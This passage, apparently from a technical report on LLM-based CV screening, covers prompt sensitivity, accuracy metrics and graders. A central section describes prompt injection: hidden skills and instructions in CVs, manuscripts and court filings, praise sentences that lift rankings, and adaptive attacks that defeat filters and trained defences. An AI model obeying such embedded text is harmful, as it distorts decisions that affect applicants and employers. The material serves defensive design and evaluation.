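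Scoring each applicant with several equivalent prompts and averaging the scores makes the result less dependent on any one prompt. If the variations are independent, averaging five scores cuts the standard deviation from 2.5 to about 1.1 points, and averaging twenty cuts it to about 0.6. A single prompt can still decide the result for an applicant near the pass mark. The applicant in the example passes with an average of 70.2, but would fail with 69.5 without the prompt that gave 73. Averaging also can't remove an error that occurs with every prompt, such as a misunderstanding of a foreign degree.

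The extra calls take time. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5-mini took about 5.1 seconds to judge a CV. For 1,000 applicants processed one after another, that is about 1.4 hours with one prompt and seven hours with five. Running calls in parallel saves time but not money. The provider could score everyone with one prompt and use the other four only for applicants within five points of the pass mark. If a fifth of applicants fell in that range, the average would be 1.8 calls per applicant instead of five. However, applicants whose first score happened to fall more than five points below the pass mark would not be rescored.

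To compare two applicants, the provider can present the pair in both orders and accept the result only if the same person wins twice. This doubles the number of calls and leaves some pairs undecided. Lists are harder because four CVs have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so the provider can only average the results over a random sample of orders. Shuffling the list once and accepting the result takes only one call. It stops the system from always favouring names from the same part of the alphabet, but each applicant's result can still depend on the position they were randomly given.

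Telling the model to ignore the order takes even less effort. The basic prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* includes an instruction not to favour the first candidate. The models in *Can AI Judge You?* favoured the second, so such an instruction could address the wrong bias.

Scoring each CV in its own prompt removes the effect of applicant order but requires a separate model call for each CV. It also works only if the scores are meaningful. According to *Can AI Judge You?*, the same number means different things in different models, and a model may change a CV's score without changing its recommendation. A pass mark of 70 that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

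### Training for prompt independence

Developers can also train a model on many phrasings of the same task. Sadrieh examined why this works less well than hoped. Each phrasing produces its own gradient, the set of adjustments to the model's parameters that would improve its answers. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size.

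Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest 20% of the adjustments for each phrasing. For each parameter, it then finds which sign, positive or negative, has the larger total and averages only the adjustments with that sign. If the adjustments for three phrasings are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, the ordinary average is +0.2, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random rather than by size.

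He trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on eleven new ones. Both methods roughly halved the variance between prompts on single examples for the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, though the 1-billion-parameter model lost some accuracy as a result. The advantage disappeared for the two 8-billion-parameter models, where he trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation. Those larger models were already steadier, with a best variance below 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the best small ones. Su and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from size when they compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

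Shuffling all the phrasings together in training gave the highest accuracy for three of Sadrieh's four models, but it didn't reliably reduce the variance. Su and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with varied separators, and it stayed just as sensitive to them.

One training run with several phrasings took Sadrieh six to ten hours, using one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. A company that runs its own model could manage that, but one that rents a model usually can't retrain it this way. A steadier model also doesn't necessarily give better answers. Sadrieh examined six questions on which ordinary training had left the 1-billion-parameter model especially erratic. After Prompt-TIES, the model's answers to four of them no longer changed with the phrasing, but one of those four answers was wrong.

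## Inputs written to mislead the model, and the defences against them

Applicants can also write a CV to manipulate its score, and they can adapt to the provider's defences. Several defences that blocked nearly every attack from a fixed list have failed against attacks tailored to them. Designs that limit what a misled model can do have done better in tests, though they can't establish whether an applicant's claims are true.

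### Definitions in the draft European standard

In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282, for comment. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical or expected one and causes significantly different, unwanted behaviour. Its example is noise patterns added to an image so that a recognition system misclassifies it.

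In direct prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system input containing instructions meant to make it behave contrary to its intended use. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts such instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page. An applicant who types an instruction of this kind into a recruitment chatbot is attempting direct injection, while hiding it in a CV is indirect injection because the recruiter is the user and the CV is data.

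Both definitions of injection require the input to contain instructions. A CV with an invisible list of skills contains no instructions, so it meets neither definition, although researchers often count it as prompt injection. It could still be an adversarial example if the added text is short enough to count as a "small" change, but the draft's definition sets no limit on what counts as small.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

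Older software had a similar problem. If a website looks up applicants by pasting a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command first and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value.

This works because database commands have a strict grammar. Natural language has no equivalent, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A CV may legitimately contain an instruction, such as a request to ask before contacting a referee. The model receives the CV and the developer's instructions as a single sequence of tokens, and any markers between them are also tokens. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements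 by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation.

### Who has a motive

Some people supply the document on which a system judges them, and they could gain by misleading the model. An applicant could get an interview, and a student whose essay a model marks could get a better grade. Someone claiming a benefit or an insurance payment could attach a letter with hidden text meant to make the claim look stronger or to discourage further checks.

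Outsiders can also have a motive to mislead the model. If the scorer searches the web to check whether a foreign diploma meets the job's requirements, a company that sells worthless diplomas could plant instructions for the scorer on its website. All its customers would then benefit, including those who did not know about the instructions.

### Hidden text in real CVs

The largest field measurement, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. Its main detector finds PDF text that is invisible to a person looking at the page, and a language model then judges whether somebody hid it to manipulate screening. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

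More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden qualifications, most often lists of skills. Hidden instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged CVs in the more recent of two datasets and 4.3% in the other. At these rates, 10,000 CVs would include about 100 with hidden text, but only about 4 to 11 with hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden skills may work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many systems first convert a CV into fields and match keywords.

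People hid text in CVs before language models were used to screen them. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs flagged for hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The number of flagged CVs in the newer dataset still grew, because hireEZ was receiving more CVs.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a lower bound, but it could be too high or too low. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms. They found no hidden text in 100 CVs that two detectors had passed, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. They had no data on hiring decisions, so they can't show whether the hidden text helped anyone.

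Other estimates vary widely. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, or about 100,000 a year, according to The Star (2025). A company executive told The Independent that the share of all its CVs was probably in single digits, while the hiring platform Greenhouse put its own figure at 1%. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted using hidden text or prompts. The survey and scan figures could differ a good deal without either being wrong, because the survey counted people rather than documents. The scans are the better guide to what a screening system will receive.

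### Cases in universities, peer review and courts

*PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a tool for finding hidden prompts, reports them in numerous CVs and in doctoral and coursework theses. Some hidden prompts are attempts to cheat, but some authors use them to find out whether somebody has put their document through a language model.

Some researchers have hidden text in their manuscripts to influence AI tools used in peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such preprints, 15 of them with instructions to give a favourable review or recommend acceptance.

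In August 2026 a court in Connecticut barred a plaintiff from filing documents electronically because he had hidden instructions for AI in a filing, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) notes that the court does not use AI, so the attempt could not have worked. 404 Media reports that a person working at the court noticed the hidden text.

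Two lawyers hid text telling a Brazilian court's AI tools not to challenge their petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The court's AI flagged the text and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Such reports cover only people who were caught, so we cannot estimate from them how often hidden instructions succeed.

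### How far one sentence can move a candidate

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how prompt injection affects candidate rankings. In a single prompt, they gave a model an IT support job description and ten invented CVs and asked it to rank the candidates. In the single-injection tests, they added one sentence to one CV that either praised the candidate or instructed the model to favour them. They ran each test 100 times.

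In some tests, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In others, five candidates had ten years' experience and the rest had five. The table shows the average number of places gained.

| Model and candidate | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced candidate in a mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ten equal candidates | 0.6 | 2.4 |
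| GPT-4o-mini, less experienced candidate in a mixed group | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among ten equally qualified candidates the average rank is 5.5, so a candidate can gain at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore ranked the altered CV at or near the top most of the time. In the mixed group, a less experienced candidate would start in about eighth place if the model ranked people by experience. A gain of 6.5 places would move that candidate above most of the better-qualified candidates.

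The gains shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 they approached zero once about 80% had done so. If about 1% of real CVs contain hidden text, this decline gives providers little protection, because the gains are largest when few applicants try it.

The test covered one job, two short sentences and two models that newer ones have since overtaken. The models also read the CVs directly, without a parser. Still, the result for praise is a problem for defences that filter out instructions, because a sentence praising the candidate is not an instruction and many honest CVs contain one.

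Manipulation may not require an added sentence. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a paper's scientific evidence fixed and repeatedly changed its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback. Across three reviewing models, the method succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. The sensitivity to presentation that Chen and Xiao found in CV scoring could be exploited in the same way.

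### Fixed and adaptive tests of defences

Researchers usually report the attack success rate against a defence, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. Many measure it with a fixed list of attacks. A defence can do well on such a list by recognising the attacks' wording, so it may still fail when an attacker rephrases them. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the defence it targets.

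*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates attacks on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or online banking. The simulated attacker controls some text that the agent will read and tries to make the agent take an action the user did not request. The attacker does not know which defence the agent has and learns only how often each attempt succeeds. A separate language model uses these results to write a new attempt, for up to six rounds per target.

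Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models. These are the attack success rates for four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | System design | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still prevented some attacks. But a provider that relied on the fixed test would have expected PIGuard to prevent all of them.

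An attack's success depends on the model as well as the defence. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 even with no defence, so a low success rate on that model is no evidence that a defence works.

A job applicant is in a weaker position than this simulated attacker in one respect, since most applicants get a single yes or no, perhaps weeks later, and can't tell what caused it. However, they can practise on a publicly available model, and a CV-writing service could compare results across many customers. The bigger difference is that AutoDojo measures whether an agent takes a forbidden action, while an applicant usually wants a wrong score from a system that is meant to produce scores.

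### Instructions in the prompt

The cheapest defence is to mark the beginning and end of the CV and tell the model to treat everything between the markers as data. The provider can also repeat the task after the CV (a sandwich defence) or mark the untrusted text to distinguish it from instructions (spotlighting). All three defences can be used with a rented model and add few tokens.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that marking off the CV in this way stopped every attack in a test with 104 artificial documents, while 16.7% of attacks succeeded when only filters were used. But Barach used a simulated screener instead of a language model, and programmed it to ignore any instructions inside the marked section. The perfect result follows from that rule, so it does not show whether a real model would ignore those instructions.

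Tests on real models are less encouraging. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off. An automatic attacker then tried to extract them through chat, making ten attempts per round. Marking the user's input with tags failed in round 84, telling the model which text had priority failed in round 247, and a sandwich defence failed in round 277.

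These results show that the model's resistance has a limit, but not that a single CV would get through, since no applicant will get 840 attempts at one vacancy. Narisetty and colleagues also summarise work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and sandwich defences. Those attackers had far more knowledge and computing power than an applicant would, so that figure is best read as a worst case.

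Prompt instructions are worth including because they cost so little, but the provider shouldn't rely on them.

### Filters that classify inputs

A filter checks the CV before the main model reads it, and removes suspicious text or blocks the document. Most filters look for text that resembles an instruction. They are poorly suited to CVs because most hidden text in CVs contains no instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose filters on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard caught 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87, but it also flagged more than 90% of the clean CVs. The researchers chose the 100 CVs from those that both of their own detectors had flagged, so the test can't be used to compare those detectors with the general filters, but it does show that the general filters are unsuitable for finding hidden text in CVs.

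Comparing what a person sees with what the software extracts works better, because it doesn't depend on the wording. Zhang and colleagues' main detector took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per CV. A second detector, which has a model compare an image of each page with the extracted text, took 25 seconds and cost $0.0134. About 7% of its flags were false alarms, compared with 14% for the main detector, but it caught fewer manipulated CVs.

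False alarms came from decorative text, fragments of watermarks and similar leftovers. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that the cheaper detector would wrongly flag about 18 in 10,000 people. Rejecting them automatically would be unfair, so the provider can instead remove the invisible text, score what remains and keep a record for the recruiter.

This check doesn't catch attacks in visible text, and every attack that escaped detection in Barach's test was visible. Barach regards this as a dilemma for the attacker, because a recruiter could notice the visible text. But the recruiter would have to open the CV, and many employers buy screening systems so that recruiters don't have to open them all.

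Filters can also remove content the system needs. In AutoDojo, the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. A filter that contains a language model can also be misled by the text it examines. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, a pattern check followed by a language-model classifier failed in round 39, sooner than any other defence they tested. They did only one long run per defence, so the exact order may be partly due to chance.

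### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can train a model on documents that contain instructions and reward it for continuing with the original task. StruQ and SecAlign are research methods of this kind. Some suppliers also train models to give the developer's instructions priority over text from other sources.

According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, adaptive attacks by Jia and colleagues succeeded nearly 100% of the time against StruQ on one set of tests and 88% of the time against SecAlign. The success rates originally reported for both defences were near zero. The attacks require access to the model's parameters, which an applicant would not have for a commercial model.

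Narisetty and colleagues also cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 that show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. In tests of coding agents, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others. Anthropic has since released newer models.

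A provider that rents its model can't train it this way, but it can choose between models. To compare them, it could add harmless test instructions to copies of its own CVs and score each copy alongside the original. It could use Barach's definition, which counts an attack as successful if the model obeyed an instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict moved up to the most favourable category. The 10-point margin matters because scores can vary by a few points without any attack.

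### Keeping untrusted text away from anything that can act

The fourth approach is to assume that a model will sometimes follow an embedded instruction, and to limit the damage. An early example is the Dual-LLM design by the programmer Simon Willison. One model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text. Ordinary software controls what passes between them.

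For a system that processes documents, the design has four steps:

1. The provider fixes the sequence of operations before any model reads the document. Nothing in the document can add an operation or change the order.
2. A reading model receives one document. It has no tools and can't see other people's documents, so if it follows an embedded instruction, all it can do is return a wrong answer.
3. The answer has to fit fixed types, such as a date, a number within a range, a yes or no, or an entry from a closed list. Ordinary code rejects anything else. A year field has no room for a sentence, so the instruction can't travel to the next component.
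4. Components that can act, for instance by changing a ranking or sending an email, receive only the accepted values. Code checks each action against rules the provider has written, such as a rule that messages may go only to the address on the application form.

A single free-text field weakens the third step, because if the reading model is allowed to return a summary and another model reads it, the summary can contain an instruction. The system can still store free text for a recruiter, as long as no later model receives it.

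Research systems add further controls. CaMeL labels each value with its origin and with who may receive it, and a program checks the labels before any tool runs. Progent compares every tool call with a list of permitted ones. These checks don't depend on recognising an attack, so rephrasing alone doesn't get an attack past them.

In AutoDojo, system designs resisted attacks better than filters did. The difference was clearest when a user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With the filter PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54.2% of such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task. With the system designs Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack's success rate never exceeded 11% on any type of task. For a screening system, this means specifying the task completely and never letting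 a CV determine what happens next.

These defences can make agents less useful. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. DRIFT cut Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE reduced completion by at most 7 points. Task completion should fall less in a screening system than in a general agent, because a screening system repeats the same few operations for every applicant and the provider can plan them all in advance.

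Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent lowered the average attack success rate over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used only one template for that attack and treat the result as consistent with, but not proof of, the idea that such designs are harder to defeat.

Deep and colleagues used ordinary code to block any response containing text from the model's secret instructions, and found no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. All the defences that relied on the model eventually failed. However, the researchers measured leaks by searching responses for the same secrets and phrases, so an altered secret could have escaped both the filter and the count. They could also give the code the exact secrets to look for, but a screening system can't be checked this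 way because nobody knows an applicant's correct score in advance. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose testing tools the paper recommends.

### The design applied to job applications

In the screening system, software first extracts the visible text of each CV and sets aside anything hidden. The parser, a language model without tools, reads that text and fills in a short schema. Code checks the type of every value and checks that the supporting quotation appears in the visible text. A formula written by the provider then calculates the score from the accepted values, and ordinary software sorts the applicants, so no model processes two applicants together.

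The same rule applies to web pages. If the system has to look up a foreign diploma, a separate model can read the page and return one entry from a fixed list of qualification levels. An exact lookup in an official table would be safer, because a diploma seller can't edit the table.

The table follows several kinds of text through this design.

| Text in the CV | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
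| Hidden order to rank the applicant first | Software sets it aside before the parser runs | Stopped |
| Visible order to rank the applicant first | The parser may try to follow it, but the schema has no field for a rank | Cannot set the rank |
| Visible order to record ten years' experience | Code calculates experience from job dates and checks the dates against the CV | Stopped, unless the dates in the CV are false too |
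| Hidden list of skills | Software sets it aside | Stopped |
| Visible praise for the applicant | No field accepts it | Does not reach the score |
| Visible false claim to hold a certificate | The parser copies it, and every check passes | Raises the score |

An instruction in a CV to rank the applicant first fails even if the parser is completely misled, because the parser can't write to the ranking and the component that sorts applicants receives only numbers. This protection works however the applicant phrases the instruction, as long as the provider keeps the components separate. If a developer later adds a model that compares the top ten CVs and writes a recommendation, the instruction could again influence the shortlist.

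Values that require judgement remain a weak point. Suppose the parser rates each applicant from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and each rating point adds 5 points to the final score. An applicant who deserves 3 on every criterion should get 75 out of 100. If an embedded instruction makes the parser give 4 each time, the score becomes 100, and every rating is still within the permitted range. Quotation checks help little, because the quoted words may be real even when the rating is too generous.

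The provider can reduce this risk by asking for facts that code can count or compare, such as job dates, licences and languages, instead of ratings. However, such facts miss much of what makes someone good at a job and may disadvantage people with unusual careers. If the provider keeps some ratings, it can give them a small weight. For example, if all ratings together are worth at most 10 points, an attack on them can add no more than 10 points, although that could still lift someone over the pass mark.

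The false certificate is a different problem, because the parser has correctly extracted what the applicant wrote. The certificate's name is on the permitted list, the date is valid and the quotation appears word for word in the CV. Keeping instructions away from the scorer would not catch the false claim, and neither would using a model immune to prompt injection. The employer has to ask for the certificate or check with the organisation named as its issuer, ideally before using the claim to decide who gets an interview.

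## Measuring accuracy and consistency for the declared figures

An employer that buys a screening system can rarely test it first, so it relies on the figures in the instructions for use. Article 15 requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics there. Article 13, quoted in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), adds that the instructions must give the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect. They must also give any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect these levels, so a figure from one good run on tidy CVs would not be enough.

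In the technical documentation, the provider must also report accuracy for specific groups and explain why its metrics suit the system. These requirements are in Annex IV of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Annex 4* page.

### How 99.8% accuracy can mean little

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that every accuracy figure depends on four choices by the provider, all of them partly value judgements: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough.

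Their example is an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people tested have melanoma. A program that always outputs "no melanoma" is correct for the other 998, so it is also 99.8% accurate, even though it never finds a cancer. The news headline they cite gives the figure as accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean the share of all-clear results that were correct. The program would score 99.8% on that measure too.

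Choosing a system by its accuracy can favour a useless one. Davenport imagines a cancer that affects 1% of people and a test that finds every case but also flags 2% of healthy people. That test is wrong 1.98% of the time, while a test that clears everyone is wrong only 1% of the time. Similarly, if 5 of 100 applicants for a popular job are suitable, a system that rejects everybody is 95% accurate.

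### Choosing and balancing metrics

Precision and recall measure false positives and false negatives separately. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real positives that the system finds. A missed melanoma usually does more harm than an unnecessary examination, so a melanoma detector needs high recall. In recruitment, rejecting a suitable applicant denies them the chance of an interview, while passing an unsuitable one wastes a few minutes of a recruiter's time. Employers will notice the wasted time but probably not the lost applicant, so a provider that listens only to its customers may give too much weight to precision.

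Precision and recall both suit extraction. If the CVs in a test contain 500 certificates and the parser returns 480 entries, of which 456 are correct, its precision is 456/480, or 95%, and its recall is 456/500, or about 91%. Precision falls when the parser invents certificates, and recall falls when it misses them. Precision also depends on how many CVs in the test have no certificates, so the provider should separately count how often the parser returns an item that is not in the CV.

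Providers often merge the two into an F-score. With precision P and recall R,

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R),

where a β above 1 gives recall more weight. With β = 1, the usual choice, a parser with 99% precision and 88% recall scores 93%, and so does one with 88% precision and 99% recall. The two would treat applicants very differently, because one overlooks certificates and the other invents them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that β has a non-linear effect, so an outsider would struggle to work out which errors the provider cared about. They favour separate figures, although the provider still has to set priorities when it decides on a minimum for each.

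Shortlists need ranking measures. Precision@K is the share of the top K applicants who are suitable, and Recall@K is the share of all suitable applicants who appear in the top K. If 20 of 60 applicants are suitable and the top ten include eight of them, Precision@10 is 80% and Recall@10 is 40%. The provider should state that the highest possible Recall@10 here is 50%, since 40% looks much worse without that context. Neither measure depends on the order within the top ten.

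All of this assumes that somebody knows which candidates are suitable. A panel of recruiters who judge the CVs independently, without seeing the system's scores, is a better reference than past hiring decisions, which carry over old biases.

### Choosing test data and a threshold

The test CVs should resemble those the system will receive, including scans and two-column layouts. Developers often use stratified sampling, which gives the test set the same proportions of chosen characteristics as the full data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of people over 50 but hardly any women over 50. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination against such a group can then go unnoticed.

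They also suggest keeping all images of one patient on the same side of the split between training and test data. In recruitment, this means keeping all applications by one person together. Related data should also stay together in bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Software draws many new test sets at random from the original cases, allowing repeats, and records how much the result varies. For a parser, the software should draw whole CVs rather than single fields, because the fields of one badly scanned CV tend to fail together.

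The acceptance threshold depends on what the system replaces. A melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists should outperform them, while a weaker one may be good enough to help general practitioners decide whom to refer. A screening system that only sets the order in which recruiters read CVs can be less accurate than one that rejects applicants without anyone reviewing them. If two recruiters agree with each other on only 85% of CVs, it is unrealistic to demand that the system agree with either of them on 95%.

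The provider should set the threshold before the test and compare it with the lower end of the confidence interval. If the system is right in 285 of 300 cases, its measured accuracy is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 97%. The provider has not yet shown that the system meets a threshold of 93%.

### What the draft ISO/IEC 23282 lists

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 23282 defines methods for evaluating systems that process language and gives guidance on selecting and interpreting them, according to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI* page. The German standards body DIN published the draft in September 2026 as *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache*. The table matches some of the standard's task types to the screening system.

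| Task type in the draft | Metrics listed | Use in the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 | Pass or fail |
| Identification of elements | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 | Certificates and job titles |
| Ranking | Precision@K, Recall@K, F1@K | Shortlist |
| Sequence generation | BLEU, ROUGE, perplexity, word and character error rates, BERTScore, COMET | Written reasons and summaries |

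The draft also has sections on human evaluation, error criteria and systems with several components. None of its headings mentions hallucination or using language models as graders, so the draft may be least useful for the written reasons, where a provider most needs guidance.

Some of its detailed rules concern reporting. In the version Davenport described in September 2025, anyone using BLEU has to state details such as whether capital letters matter and how the software splits text into tokens. These rules help other people reproduce a figure, but they don't ensure that the metric is suitable.

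### Whether word overlap can reveal a false statement

BLEU and ROUGE compare a model's output with a human-written reference text. BLEU measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Suppose the reference summary is "The applicant managed a team of two from 2014 to 2018". The table gives the scores for two possible summaries, with ROUGE reported as F1 and BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100.

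| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant managed a team of five from 2014 to 2018 | No | 91% | 91% | 70 |
| Between 2014 and 2018 they led two people | Yes | 32% | 21% | 0 |

The false summary scores best on every metric because only one word is wrong. For comparison, readers usually perceive translations scoring above 40 on BLEU as high quality, according to the draft standard's guidance on machine translation as Davenport presents it.

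In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people judged each of 200 answers by a small Mistral model. ROUGE-L, with its usual cut-off, flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but 60% of the answers it flagged were not wrong. GPT-4o mini, used as a grader, also flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but only 26% of the answers it flagged were not wrong. The researchers chose many of the answers because the two methods disagreed on them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary data.

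BERTScore, which compares vectors instead of words, can still give similar scores to conclusions drawn from correct and negated evidence. *MedMeta* (2026) had models draw medical conclusions from studies and from versions of those studies with the findings negated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average BERTScore was 0.855 with the correct evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence. For o4-mini, the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher.

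A provider can use word-overlap scores such as BLEU or ROUGE to notice that summaries have changed after an update, but it shouldn't declare those scores as evidence that the summaries are true.

### Grading claim by claim

Splitting free text into single claims and checking each one against the source works better. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, which a recruiter can understand. People can do this, or software can, with the entailment models used for source checks.

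In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested automatic metrics by planting errors in answers. They took 100 questions with known answers and produced five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. A good metric's score should fall steadily as errors increase, giving a correlation close to −1 between score and level of error.

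When language models gave each answer a single overall grade, the correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.74. With claim-by-claim methods, they ranged from −0.82 to −0.87. The comparison mixes different models, but Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both groups. Its correlation was −0.74 as an overall grader and −0.83 when it only split the answers into claims for a small entailment model to check. The overall graders were fairly small open models, so the advantage of claim-by-claim checking may be smaller with a current leading model. The test also checked answers to general-knowledge questions against a reference answer, whereas a CV summary has to be checked against the CV itself.

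### Language models as graders

A grader is a language model whose prompt contains instructions, the text to assess and often a source or reference answer. It returns a rating or a verdict such as yes or no. Graders make it practical to check thousands of summaries, but they have the same weaknesses as the component they check.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five wordings of each grading prompt on five models and twelve datasets, and had people confirm that the wordings described the same task. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five runs with the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. With different wordings, the average was 0.40 in their table and 0.24 in their text. They do not explain the discrepancy, but the drop is large either way. Ten human annotators who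 worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

Checking whether an answer followed from supplied evidence was the most stable task, with an average kappa of 0.69, which is encouraging for a provider that checks summaries against CVs. Kappa was only 0.28 for judging open-ended answers on a ten-point scale. Rewording also changed 43% of the positions when graders ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to one set of questions. A seemingly harmless edit to the grading prompt could therefore change which of two parsers a provider chooses.

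Subasic and colleagues recommend using several wordings of the prompt and accepting a verdict only if more than half agree. This raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42–0.49 for the original prompts to 0.55–0.63. But part of the gain seems to come from leaving out the difficult cases. When they filled those cases in with the average rating, the method beat simple averaging on only one of three datasets. Disagreement between wordings is probably best treated as a reason for a person to review the case.

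The declared figures also depend on the grader. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in scores reflected shared judgments of how the texts differed. Figures from different graders may therefore not be comparable, so the provider should name the grader's exact version and keep its prompt.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

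A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of good claims will report errors in about 5% of the claims in a perfect set of summaries. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct for this with a sample that people have also labelled.

Let θ be the true share of supported claims and p the share that the grader accepts. Let q₁ be the probability that it accepts a supported claim, and q₀ the probability that it rejects an unsupported one. The grader accepts most supported claims and, by mistake, some unsupported ones, so

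p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of 2,000 claims from the summaries. In a separate sample, it accepts 95 of 100 claims that people found supported and rejects 80 of 100 that they found unsupported. The corrected share of supported claims is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 93.3%. The raw figure is therefore too low here, though it would have been too high if the true share had been below 80%.

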